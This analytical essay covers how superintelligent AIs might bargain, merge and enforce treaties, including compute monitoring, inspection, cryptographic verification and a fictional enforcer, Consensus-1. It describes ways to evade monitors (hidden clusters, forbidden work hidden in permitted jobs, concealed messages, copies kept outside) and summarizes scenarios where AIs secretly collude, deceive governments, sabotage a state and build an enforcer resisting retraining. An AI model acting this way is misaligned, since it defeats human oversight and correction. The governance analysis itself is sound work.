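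When the parties share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change. The machine then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had recommended for groups. Critch also shows that the efficient policy is the one a single agent would follow if it believed that a hidden coin flip had determined both how the world works and which goals it should pursue. With probability *w*, A's beliefs about the world are correct and A's goals are the ones to pursue. Otherwise, B's are. This agent is a standard maximizer, except that it treats evidence about the world as evidence about what it should want.

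The bet is efficient only according to the beliefs the parties hold when they make it. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average from the bet, and they would have been better off with half a cake each. With a joint successor, the stakes could be everything the parties own. A party that made a few confident mistakes early could lose nearly all its weight and have no resources left to renegotiate with.

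Critch's result also assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees. Their disagreement seems unlikely to last if Bob has seen evidence Alice hasn't, because she should then move towards his view. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. Parties might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. An efficient deal also isn't necessarily fair or even acceptable, since a machine that ignores Bob completely can be efficient. The parties still have to choose the starting weights, and each will refuse to take part if it could do better alone.

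### Whether AIs would coordinate cheaply

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging, and discusses what this would mean for law and for AIs that accept human correction. Several people doubted his premise in the discussion that followed.

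Like Leskelä, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that advanced AIs would have explicit utility functions. Dai replied that the AIs could merge without them by isolating the parts of each network that encode its goals and building an AI that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He accepted that the AIs would probably have to look inside those parts to bargain over the weights. If the goals were too entangled with the rest of the network to be isolated, he expected AIs with separable goals to win out eventually, because only they could merge with each other.

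This last argument works only if separable designs are nearly as capable as entangled ones, and Dai gave no evidence that they would be. Several AIs with separable goals must also exist at about the same time, since one alone would have nothing to merge with. Another problem is that a network that scores familiar situations sensibly may give absurdly high scores to unfamiliar ones, which a powerful successor would then seek out.

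Ngo also thought AIs might find coordination harder than humans do. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from a government or act anonymously. Software that can copy itself anywhere in the world could break an agreement and escape punishment. AIs might also find it harder to predict each other than humans do.

Dai answered more generally that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will be able to explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution could. He argued that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans do, and that competition will favour them. This makes it plausible that good coordinators will appear at some point, but it doesn't explain how anyone would punish an AI that had scattered copies of itself. A completed merger reduces the need for punishment, because the originals have given up their resources, but it makes it more important to find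 every copy before the transfer.

Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face. He had argued earlier that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision can still swerve into each other. Dai thought most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. He pointed to large companies, which lose a great deal to shirking, infighting and the cost of supervising staff, and where nobody can enforce an agreement to stop the shirking and infighting.

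Another commenter saw bargaining as the bigger obstacle, citing children fighting over a toy and couples arguing about the dishes. Dai replied that easier enforcement alone would probably make coordination much less difficult. He may be right about companies, but enforcement isn't always enough. In the war example, A and B could have a perfect way to build a successor and still fight because each insisted on 60 units.

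Some commenters expected AIs to get better at cheating as well as at cooperating. Dai agreed that they would get better at cheating humans, but saw no reason to think they would get better at cheating each other, because they would also get better at detecting it. His argument is most convincing for AIs of similar ability. Others noted that humans already do something like merging when they raise children, or when noble families arrange marriages to avoid wars. Dai pointed out that parents usually hand over their resources as late as they can, whereas merging AIs would do it as soon as possible.

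He later argued that AIs may well end up with explicit goals anyway, since an agent that improves itself would want goals that are hard to corrupt and easy to show to others. AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. He thought both routes would be easier for an AI with simple goals, such as a paperclip maximizer, than for one with complicated goals like those of humans.

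## How could a treaty between superintelligent parties be monitored?

Parties that cannot agree on a joint successor, or do not trust one enough to shut themselves down for it, remain separate agents with separate goals. If they also cannot read each other's goals, something outside them has to make a treaty binding. That may take coercive monitoring, which is inspection that a party cannot refuse or evade without penalty.

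In the trust game, a penalty above 2 keeps B honest if A always notices a breach. If A notices only some breaches, the penalty has to be larger. Let *g* be B's gain from cheating, *p* the chance that A detects it, and *F* the penalty if A does. B loses on average by cheating when *pF* is greater than *g*, which is the deterrence condition. If the gain is 2, the penalty must be above 8 when the chance of detection is 25%, and above 40 when it is 5%. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but B cannot lose more than everything it has.

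The penalty can simply be the loss of the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state B that might secretly build weapons and a state A that watches it. In each period, B's effort has a chance λ of succeeding, in which case everyone finds out. If it hasn't succeeded, A has a chance τ of detecting it. Either way, A ends the deal, and B loses its share of the surplus *S*, the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let *G* be how much better off B is with the weapons than if A catches it, and *k* the cost of the effort. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can hold if

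[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, makes B 1 unit worse off, and would make B 50 units better off if it succeeded. The temptation on the right-hand side is then 4. If the treaty saves the parties 10 units, A needs a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort each period. If it saves them 5, A needs a 78% chance.

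### When a penalty comes too late

The deterrence condition assumes that somebody can still punish B after the breach. That assumption fails for a breakout, a breach that gives the violator a decisive advantage before the others can respond. As with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim can no longer retaliate, so the size of the treaty's penalty makes no difference. Monitoring therefore has to detect a breakout early enough for the others to stop it.

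Suppose B needs 30 days to break out, and inspectors come every 10 days. Each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding the attempt. The chance that all three inspections miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so one attempt in eight succeeds.

Whether B tries to break out depends on what it could gain. If a successful breakout is worth 100 to B, keeping the treaty is worth 4 and a failed attempt is worth nothing, then a one-in-eight chance of success gives B an expected 12.5 from trying, so it will try. A penalty of 10 for failed attempts lowers this to 3.75, which is just enough to deter it. But A might still reject the treaty, because if B is reckless or miscalculates, it could try anyway and would have a one-in-eight chance of destroying A.

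The 12.5% figure also depends on A being able to stop B as soon as it finds out. If A needs 10 days to respond, the third inspection comes too late and a quarter of attempts succeed. If B finds a way to break out in 15 days, it may face only one inspection, and half of its attempts succeed even if A responds instantly. More frequent inspections help a great deal in theory. If inspectors came every other day, B would evade all 15 inspections in only one of 32,768 attempts. But extra inspections won't help if B is working at a site the inspectors don't know about, because every inspection will miss it for the same reason.

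More frequent inspections also produce more false alarms. If each inspection has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest party, 36 inspections a year have about a 30% chance of at least one false accusation. Inspecting every other day raises this to 84%. False accusations would be tolerable if they led only to a closer look, but a party that fears a breakout may feel it has to attack at once.

Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about breakout. They prove that if inspections give A no military advantage, a deal is possible even when B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A would respond slowly. B would be just as fast and A just as slow without a deal, so with good enough monitoring, the deal leaves A no worse off militarily and saves both sides the cost of arming. This holds only if A keeps all the defences it would have had without a treaty. If A dismantles them because it trusts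 the treaty, a breakout will hurt it more than if it had never signed.

### Chips, power and factories

Advanced AI currently needs a lot of specialised hardware, which is easier to find than software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The treaty would bind states, but AI parties would need much of the same hardware.

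The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. To enforce the ban, states would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

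| Cluster size, in H100s | Time needed to reach the training ban | When inspectors should have found all such clusters | Use of satellites in finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

All but the largest clusters would have to be found within roughly the time they would need to reach the banned level. Reaching that level would not in itself be a breakout, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous.

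The clusters that could exceed a compute limit fastest are also the hardest to hide. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes substations and transmission lines, and satellites can detect the heat from the site. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case one of them conceals a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, site visits and informants to find clusters of 100 chips.

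A superintelligent monitor could probably combine small clues, such as an odd delivery and a slightly warm warehouse, much better than an intelligence agency can. But a superintelligent cheat could spread its work over hundreds of small sites or design chips that use less power. The draft treaty bans research into both decentralised training and more efficient chips. When people do the research, inspectors can enforce such a ban partly by tracking who works where. But an AI could do it on computers it already owns, without hiring anyone or publishing anything.

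Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. The treaty would then have to cover much smaller clusters, which inspectors already struggle to find. Superintelligent researchers might improve algorithms much faster than people have.

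Chip factories are the easiest place to start. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The draft would also let the coalition cap yearly production, so that no state could stockpile chips and then withdraw. These checks would work on AI parties as long as they bought their chips from the same few suppliers. They would work much less well on a party that had built its own factories or invented a different kind of computer, so inspectors would need to begin counting before any party could do that. They would also need to find chips that are already untracked. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower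 figure would be enough to fill the largest cluster in the table.

The parties could also make a breakout slower by destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires. They decided against this because existing AI systems are useful and they consider monitoring feasible. AI parties would have a stronger objection, since they run on those chips.

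### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what each one is computing. The draft treaty lets them station people and cameras in data centres, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun jobs to check that the operator described them truthfully. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that allow a data centre to run old models but not to train new ones. The operator has to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't verify.

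Rerunning a sample of jobs could be a useful check that takes fairly little computing power. If B disguises a forbidden project as 300 ordinary jobs and the monitor reruns a random 1% of all jobs, the chance that it picks none of the 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The monitor therefore needs only about a hundredth of B's computing power, but it also needs a reliable record of what went into and came out of B's machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's network connections and records the traffic so that the parties can check it later.

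These checks show whether B ran the program it declared, but not whether the program is harmless. A superintelligent cheat might hide forbidden work inside a permitted job, which would still give the same result when the monitor repeated it. It might also hide a message inside ordinary-looking traffic. Scher and colleagues say that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Their treaty can rely mostly on the first kind of verification because it is meant to take effect before superintelligence exists. In a treaty between superintelligent parties, the dangerous systems would already be running, and B could design a weapon just by thinking, without training anything.

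To rule that out, A would have to understand B's reasoning, which is difficult for the same reasons that reading another agent's goals is difficult. A treaty about physical things would be easier to monitor. B would still have to build any weapon it designed, and A could look for evidence of factories, raw materials and launch sites without understanding B's reasoning.

Human informants are another part of the MIRI scheme that might not carry over. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size, because even a secret state project involves many people, some of whom may fear superintelligence. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protects their families. An AI party might consist of thousands of copies with the same goals, none of which would have any reason to inform on the others. Any people who worked at its sites could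 still inform on it.

A state that suspects a particular site can request a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each state must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. However, every inspection needs the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also continue to gather their own intelligence, though. AI parties of roughly equal power would have to avoid giving each other such a veto. They would also need a faster procedure, because software can delete its files in seconds, while a state would find it hard to empty a data centre of chips in 24 hours with others watching.

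### What an inspection gives away

Inspections can harm even a party that is keeping the treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Party A has to see enough to catch party B cheating, but the same access may reveal where B is vulnerable. If A learns too much, it may do better by attacking B than by keeping the deal. Suppose A needs an 80% chance of detecting a breach, but B can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance. They will not reach a deal, although both would be better off with one.

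In one well-known case, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections could therefore never reassure Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

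Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in the settings they studied, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. Resistance to inspections is therefore a common problem, though it may not have caused all of that spending.

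Inspections are more dangerous to the inspected party when they reveal more than whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans, one on producing the material for nuclear bombs and one on turning it into bombs. Producing the material is slow and requires a few large plants. Turning it into bombs is quick, resembles ordinary explosives testing and could happen on any military base, so inspectors would have to look inside many bases. By the same reasoning, chip factories should be fairly safe to open to inspectors, while an AI's computations would be very dangerous to reveal, because the same machines might store its military plans, details of the flaws in its defences and everything it knows about its rivals.

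Monitoring could also reveal a party's bargaining position. For example, parties A and B might be disputing 100 units of resources, with each willing to accept 40 rather than fight. If A learns this about B while B knows nothing about A, A can demand 60 and be confident that B will give in. B would then get 10 units less than under an equal split, even though A had not attacked it or broken any rule. Conditional disclosure, where B reveals its secrets only to a party already committed not to exploit them, would help if A's commitment covered bargaining as well as attack.

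Better technology doesn't necessarily make a treaty easier to monitor. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists three things that determine whether a new technology makes arms control easier: how much a state can see without the other's cooperation, whether it can show that it controls the information it collects, and how the technology affects concealment. Satellites do well on the first. AI is harder to judge because it helps inspectors find violations but also helps them work out secrets from the same data.

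Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that a better monitor can make agreement on AI development less likely. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its records may hand over fewer of them. The rival then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. The first state also has to consider what the rival's future systems might learn from records it hands over today. This would be a particular problem for superintelligent parties, which might reconstruct a great deal from a few power readings.

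Daley also points out that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

### Could cryptography protect the secrets?

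A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B might use one to prove that its computers had stayed within the treaty's limits without showing A what they had computed. If that worked, A could verify B's compliance without learning anything it could exploit.

Such proofs currently take too much computation for routine use on large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that a full cryptographic proof that a model with billions of parameters produced a given answer can take hundreds of seconds. They propose a method that requires less computation. The operator first publishes a digital fingerprint of the whole computation, which prevents it from changing the record later. The checker then asks to see a few randomly chosen entries.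 This gives good statistical evidence that the operator used the right model, but it is weaker than a full proof and reveals those entries to the checker.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers whether a check can be both quick and private. In one example, an AI uses an employee's medical records to judge whether the person is fit for work, and the employer wants to verify the conclusion without seeing the records. The paper cites earlier results showing that when a computation relies on an outside source of answers, quick checks have limits even if privacy doesn't matter.

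Superintelligent parties might find much more efficient proofs, but the main difficulty would remain, because a proof covers only the computations that B declares. It can show that a declared data centre obeyed the rules, but not that B has no other data centre. The parties would also have to turn a rule such as "no weapons research" into a precise mathematical statement, which is much harder than limiting the number of operations. Even the schedule of proofs can reveal information. Daley notes that a series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Most cryptography also relies on certain problems being too hard to solve, and a party might doubt that they are too hard for a superintelligent rival.

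Cryptography is most useful once inspectors have found nearly all of the chips. They could then rely on cryptographic proofs for the declared machines and use intrusive searches only to look for hidden ones.

### A shared home for AIs

The parties could also move into a computing environment designed for monitoring. Douglas Reay has proposed one called GlassNet, run by a group of AIs that cooperate with each other and with humanity. When they encounter a new AI, one of them negotiates with it on the group's behalf and offers it resources in return for joining.

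A monitoring program builds a new version of the newcomer inside GlassNet, rather than letting it bring its old program, so the monitor can check the code as it builds. This resembles Dai's idea of two AIs watching each other being rebuilt. The environment's software also prevents members from taking back resources they have given to another member, so the group cannot break that part of its promise later.

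But the newcomer has to believe that the software works this way. GlassNet could be a trap that its founders built to lure in inexperienced AIs. Reay suggests that the founders create evidence from the start, by filming people at several sites as they launch the system from published code and by letting others inspect machines at random. They should then distribute the videos and code, or digital fingerprints of them, so widely that nobody could later alter every copy. This would be good evidence that the records had not changed since the launch, but weaker evidence that the films were genuine, especially to an AI that could fake such a film itself.

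The newcomer also risks revealing too much when it joins. Reay compares this to construction companies submitting sealed bids. If one company can predict that its rival will bid $1,000,000, it can bid $999,999 and win. Similarly, if an AI lets others see all of its code, they might be able to predict its every offer. Reay suggests spreading the monitoring program over many machines so that nobody could find where it was running and spy on it. The program could then read the newcomer's code without revealing it to the other members, much as an arbitrator reports only whether a party is sincere.

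Even if nobody cheats, later deals can reduce the value of a promise. Suppose the group promises a paperclip maximizer to spend an amount X on making paperclips. To admit an AI that hates paperclips, the group later agrees to make fewer of them. Reay suggests allowing for this in the original promise. If the group expects to make five such deals, it could promise each newcomer 5X/N, where N is the number of deals it actually makes. The paperclip maximizer would then get X if there are five deals and half of X if there are ten.

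Somebody could exploit this by creating 15 sham newcomers, which would raise the number of deals from five to 20 and reduce each genuine newcomer's share to a quarter of X. Reay suggests inspecting members for such schemes and giving smaller shares to newcomers with nearly identical goals. The group could also base each newcomer's share on the resources or useful algorithms it contributes. Creating sham newcomers would then be much less rewarding, because they would have little to contribute.

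People might also decide to shut GlassNet down, and its promises would end with it. Reay argues that a newcomer can allow for such risks when it decides whether to join. Suppose the group promises something worth 10. The newcomer expects a 20% chance of a shutdown and, if there is no shutdown, expects to lose a quarter of the value to later deals. The promise is then worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 6, and the newcomer should join if it expects less than 6 from staying outside. The more clearly people say in advance what they will do with GlassNet, the less the newcomer has to discount the promise, and the less the group has to offer.

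GlassNet can control only what happens inside it. As in a merger, a new member could secretly keep a copy of its old self outside GlassNet, so the members would still have to search for chips there.

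## What would keep an enforcer effective and honest?

When inspectors find a breach, somebody has to stop or punish it. A trusted third party could do this, but Dai pointed out that no third party would be left once agents had combined into two groups.

If no third party is strong enough to enforce the agreement, A and B could try threatening each other, building devices that respond automatically to a breach, or relying on weaker parties outside both groups, if there are any. Otherwise they would have to build their own third party, a new AI whose only task is enforcement.

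### Managing without a third party

If A and B enforce the treaty themselves, the victim of a breach must punish it. This works as long as the victim can survive the breach and hit back, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. It fails against a breakout, which leaves the victim unable to hit back. Even a victim that survives may see no point in retaliating.

Two parties can also keep each other honest by staying mutually dependent. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, describes a secret pact between an American AI, Agent-4, and China's leading AI, Deep-2. Each would like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs through one company's systems, and the pact holds because neither can ever take over without the other. Such a pact would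 not hold if either party might soon stop needing the other.

Retaliation would be more certain if a device could carry it out without a human decision. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn described the extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if it detected a specified attack. He thought it unacceptable, largely because nobody could control it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a milder system called Perimeter. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to officers in a bunker.

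They had good reason to be cautious. A device with a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake has a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years. AI parties could choose a gentler penalty, such as having switches turn off some of a party's chips when a monitor reports a breach. A party would then lose a few days' work to a false alarm, but one close to a breakout might willingly accept that loss. The chips' owner could also try to disconnect the switches or deceive the monitor.

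Human treaties can make punishment easier in a similar way. *Article V* of a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, would gather AI chips at declared sites. One stated advantage is that the other parties could destroy the chips more easily if their owner kept violating the treaty. By agreeing to such terms, AI parties that run on these chips would make it easier for others to destroy the hardware they need to run.

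Weaker parties could decide the outcome of a conflict between A and B. If A and B each have 100 units of military strength, ten small states with 5 each could give the victim of an attack a 150-to-100 advantage. But each small state would prefer that the others fight, and the attacker could bribe or threaten the small states one at a time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, requires each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against outsiders who try to build superintelligence, so a reluctant state could comply by standing aside.

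In the AI Futures scenario, the United States builds a coalition of this kind by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections and threatening to sanction any that run Agent-4. Its closest allies join quickly, but more than a dozen countries refuse. In Dai's case, nobody would be left to invite into such a coalition.

### Consensus-1

The enforcer that writers have described in most detail is a fictional AI called Consensus-1. It first appeared in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one.

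In the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, superintelligent AIs advise both governments. The American one, Safer-4, is loyal to its developers. The Chinese one, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets the larger share because its side is stronger. They then write a peace treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce both the public terms and the secret ones. Consensus-1 must put enforcing these terms above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

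Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's response to mass protests, and a coup removes the government. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider whether American officials could have warned Beijing while hooked up to a lie detector. They think that China would not have trusted a detector built by American AIs, and that Chinese AIs might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

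In the darker ending, both AIs are working against their makers. They present Consensus-1 to the two governments as a successor that wants both countries to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have built up conventional and biological weapons, but the United States and its loyal AI, Elara-3, have narrowly regained the lead in the AI race. All three AIs would rather make a deal than fight.

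| Version | Who designs Consensus-1 | What it secretly serves | Which humans know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, hopeful ending | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Most of space for the American side, the rest for DeepCent-2 | The White House |
| AI 2027, darker ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | The two AIs' own goals | None |
| AI Futures Project | Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 | Half of space for Deep-2, a quarter for Agent-4, a quarter for the United States and its allies | The top of the US government |

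The three AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips, so until then the treaty depends on cruder methods. The parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, and hope that hidden chips make up less than 5% of the total. The United States also carries out mass surveillance in case Agent-4 is still making biological weapons. AI Futures Project compares the final arrangement to a government, which people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. A reader commenting on the forum version, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, imagines Consensus-1 using robotic police to stop Agent-4 from taking more than its quarter.

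None of this is evidence that such an AI would work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but that he and his co-authors thought working through specific possibilities was valuable. The second scenario adds little independent support, because its author took Consensus-1 from the first. He tried one ending without it and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and found problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect the world or only his lack of imagination. He also chose to write about a deal that holds, partly because it was easier to model than one that collapses.

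### How strong it would have to be

AI 2027 claims that if a party backs out after replacing 30% of its chips with ones running Consensus-1, it has to fight those chips on its own territory as well as everything the other side has. If each party starts with 100 units of computing power, the one that backs out has 70 units against 130. Hidden data centres also become riskier, because the chips already running Consensus-1 will help to find them.

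The protection comes later if the parties are unequal. At one point in the story, the American company has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If A has 100 units and B has 20, then after A replaces 30, it still has 70 units against 50 (B's 20 plus the 30 replaced). A can back out with an advantage until it has replaced 40. In the story, the two countries time the work to finish together, but B would be safer if A went first. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that a party would lose a lot by backing out even early on.

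The share of chips an enforcer needs also depends on whom it might have to fight. If two equal parties, A and B, each hand over the same share of their chips, even a small share lets the enforcer and the defender together outmatch an attacker. If A disables everything B still controls before the enforcer can react, the enforcer needs more than a third of each side's chips to outmatch A alone. It needs more than half if A's attack also destroys the enforcer's chips on B's territory, or if A and B turn against it together. Both scenarios have Consensus-1 running on most of the world's AI chips, which would be enough in all these cases.

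This treats chips like soldiers of equal quality. But a side with a new weapon could defeat a much larger force, and an enforcer that reacted within seconds might succeed with a smaller force.

### Could it stay faithful to the treaty?

A strong enforcer is dangerous if its goals stop matching the treaty's. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They suggest that parties with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. They claim only that this is feasible, and they expect that developers could learn to give AI systems the intended goals, given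 enough time.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Written laws don't record what the people who wrote them would have thought about later inventions, but the institution could store an artificial mind that had discussed many borderline cases with its founders. It could keep copies of that mind in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair small faults.

This is harder when the founders are rivals. A mind that had talked to both A and B might have learned two readings of every vague clause. Error correction also assumes that faults are independent, which is reasonable for worn-out hardware but not for sabotage. Suppose the enforcer compares ten copies of the treaty and follows the majority. If six are in A's territory, A could try to alter all six and so control the result. If each party's territory holds five, neither party could rewrite the treaty alone,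 but either could create a tie.

The institution would also have to notice if its AI systems' goals changed as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. The institution could inform several copies in different ways and let them debate, and it could regularly reset or retest the systems that do routine work. Majority votes would guard against random drift. If each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is only about 0.09%. But a vote won't reveal the change if what they learned has changed all nine copies' goals in the same way.

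Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their argument than the rest. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider ideas that might change its goals, and could even halt technological progress. Refusing to consider ideas would be difficult for an enforcer, because it has to hear the parties' arguments to settle disputes, and superintelligent parties would look for arguments that changed its mind.

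Rival founders have one advantage over a single founder, because each will watch for drift in the enforcer that favours the other. They could each brief a fresh copy of the enforcer, much as opposing lawyers address a court. But neither would have much reason to report drift that harmed only outsiders, such as humans.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from destroying or replacing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into space. Little could threaten it except an alien civilization and the eventual exhaustion of resources.

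An enforcer between A and B would become dominant only after they had handed over much of their power. Until then, either might be able to defeat it. The case for lasting stability therefore barely applies to the first months of a treaty, which may be the most dangerous.

### Bias, capture and loopholes

The enforcer could be unfair from the start, and joint design protects only those who can inspect the result. As with a joint successor, a more capable party could hide a bias in the design, and even honest designers can make mistakes. In the 2026 scenario, the three AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their secret deal into Consensus-1's goals. Human leaders understand far less about Consensus-1. According to AI Futures Project, they accept it because the AIs can easily trick them, they see few alternatives to war, and they think the treaty is narrower than it is.

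One party could also gain control of the enforcer later, which political scientists call capture. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a proposed AI treaty that relies on national regulators being independent of politicians. It uses cases from Chinese regulation of technology, finance and energy to show how enforcement can fail. An AI enforcer would have no career to protect, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that automating a regime's critical functions also removes the danger that soldiers or officials will turn against it.

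But an AI enforcer still needs electricity, repairs and new chips. If A owned the only factory that made those chips, it could delay deliveries or put a back door in new chips. The enforcer could avoid this by running its own factories and power stations, but it would then depend even less on the parties it was meant to serve.

Loopholes let a party gain an advantage without breaking the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and navies then competed to build cruisers just within its 10,000-ton limit. Superintelligent parties would search for such gaps much more thoroughly. An enforcer that follows the exact wording would have to allow whatever they found. If it follows the treaty's purpose instead, it has to decide what that purpose is, which gives it power over questions the parties may never have discussed.

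The parties might also outgrow the enforcer. If it begins three times as strong as A and grows by 20% a year while A grows by 50%, A catches up in about five years. In the 2026 scenario, a "speed limit" on AI development replaces the original ban. This limit would help as long as Consensus-1 could detect violations. The enforcer could also improve itself, but if the chips can run only the original version, they will block better versions too. If they accept updates, anyone who gains control of the updates can control the enforcer.

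### Terms that nobody can change

Consensus-1 resists retraining so that neither party can corrupt it, but this also prevents anyone from correcting it. A mistake in the original terms could last as long as the enforcer does.

Even if nobody makes a mistake, permanent terms can lock in a division that depended on when the deal was made. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, and Elara-3 is growing stronger. They still secure three-quarters of space between them, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk everything. A year later, Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have had much less to bargain with, but because the terms are permanent, humanity never recovers the resources it gave up.

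A and B could allow amendments that both accept. They could then correct mistakes that harmed them both, and neither could change the division of resources at the other's expense. But they could still agree to remove protections for people outside the treaty, unless those people also had a veto. A fixed end date would give everyone a chance to renegotiate. It would also give A and B reason to spend the last years preparing for what follows, when a powerful enforcer would still exist.

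Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also be made stable for only a few decades at first, and for longer as its founders became more certain of what they wanted. This seems much wiser than fixing everything at once. But if votes can change the treaty, a party that can bribe, threaten or deceive the voters could change it legally, and superhuman persuasion would make that easier.

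Kokotajlo's team has since described a course it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarize in a post introducing an interview about it. In that scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement in AI. Researchers spend a decade working out how to control superintelligence before it arrives in 2040, and the parties keep the whole arrangement reversible during that time. This makes the deal easier to correct, but also easier to abandon.

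### Would the world still be multipolar?

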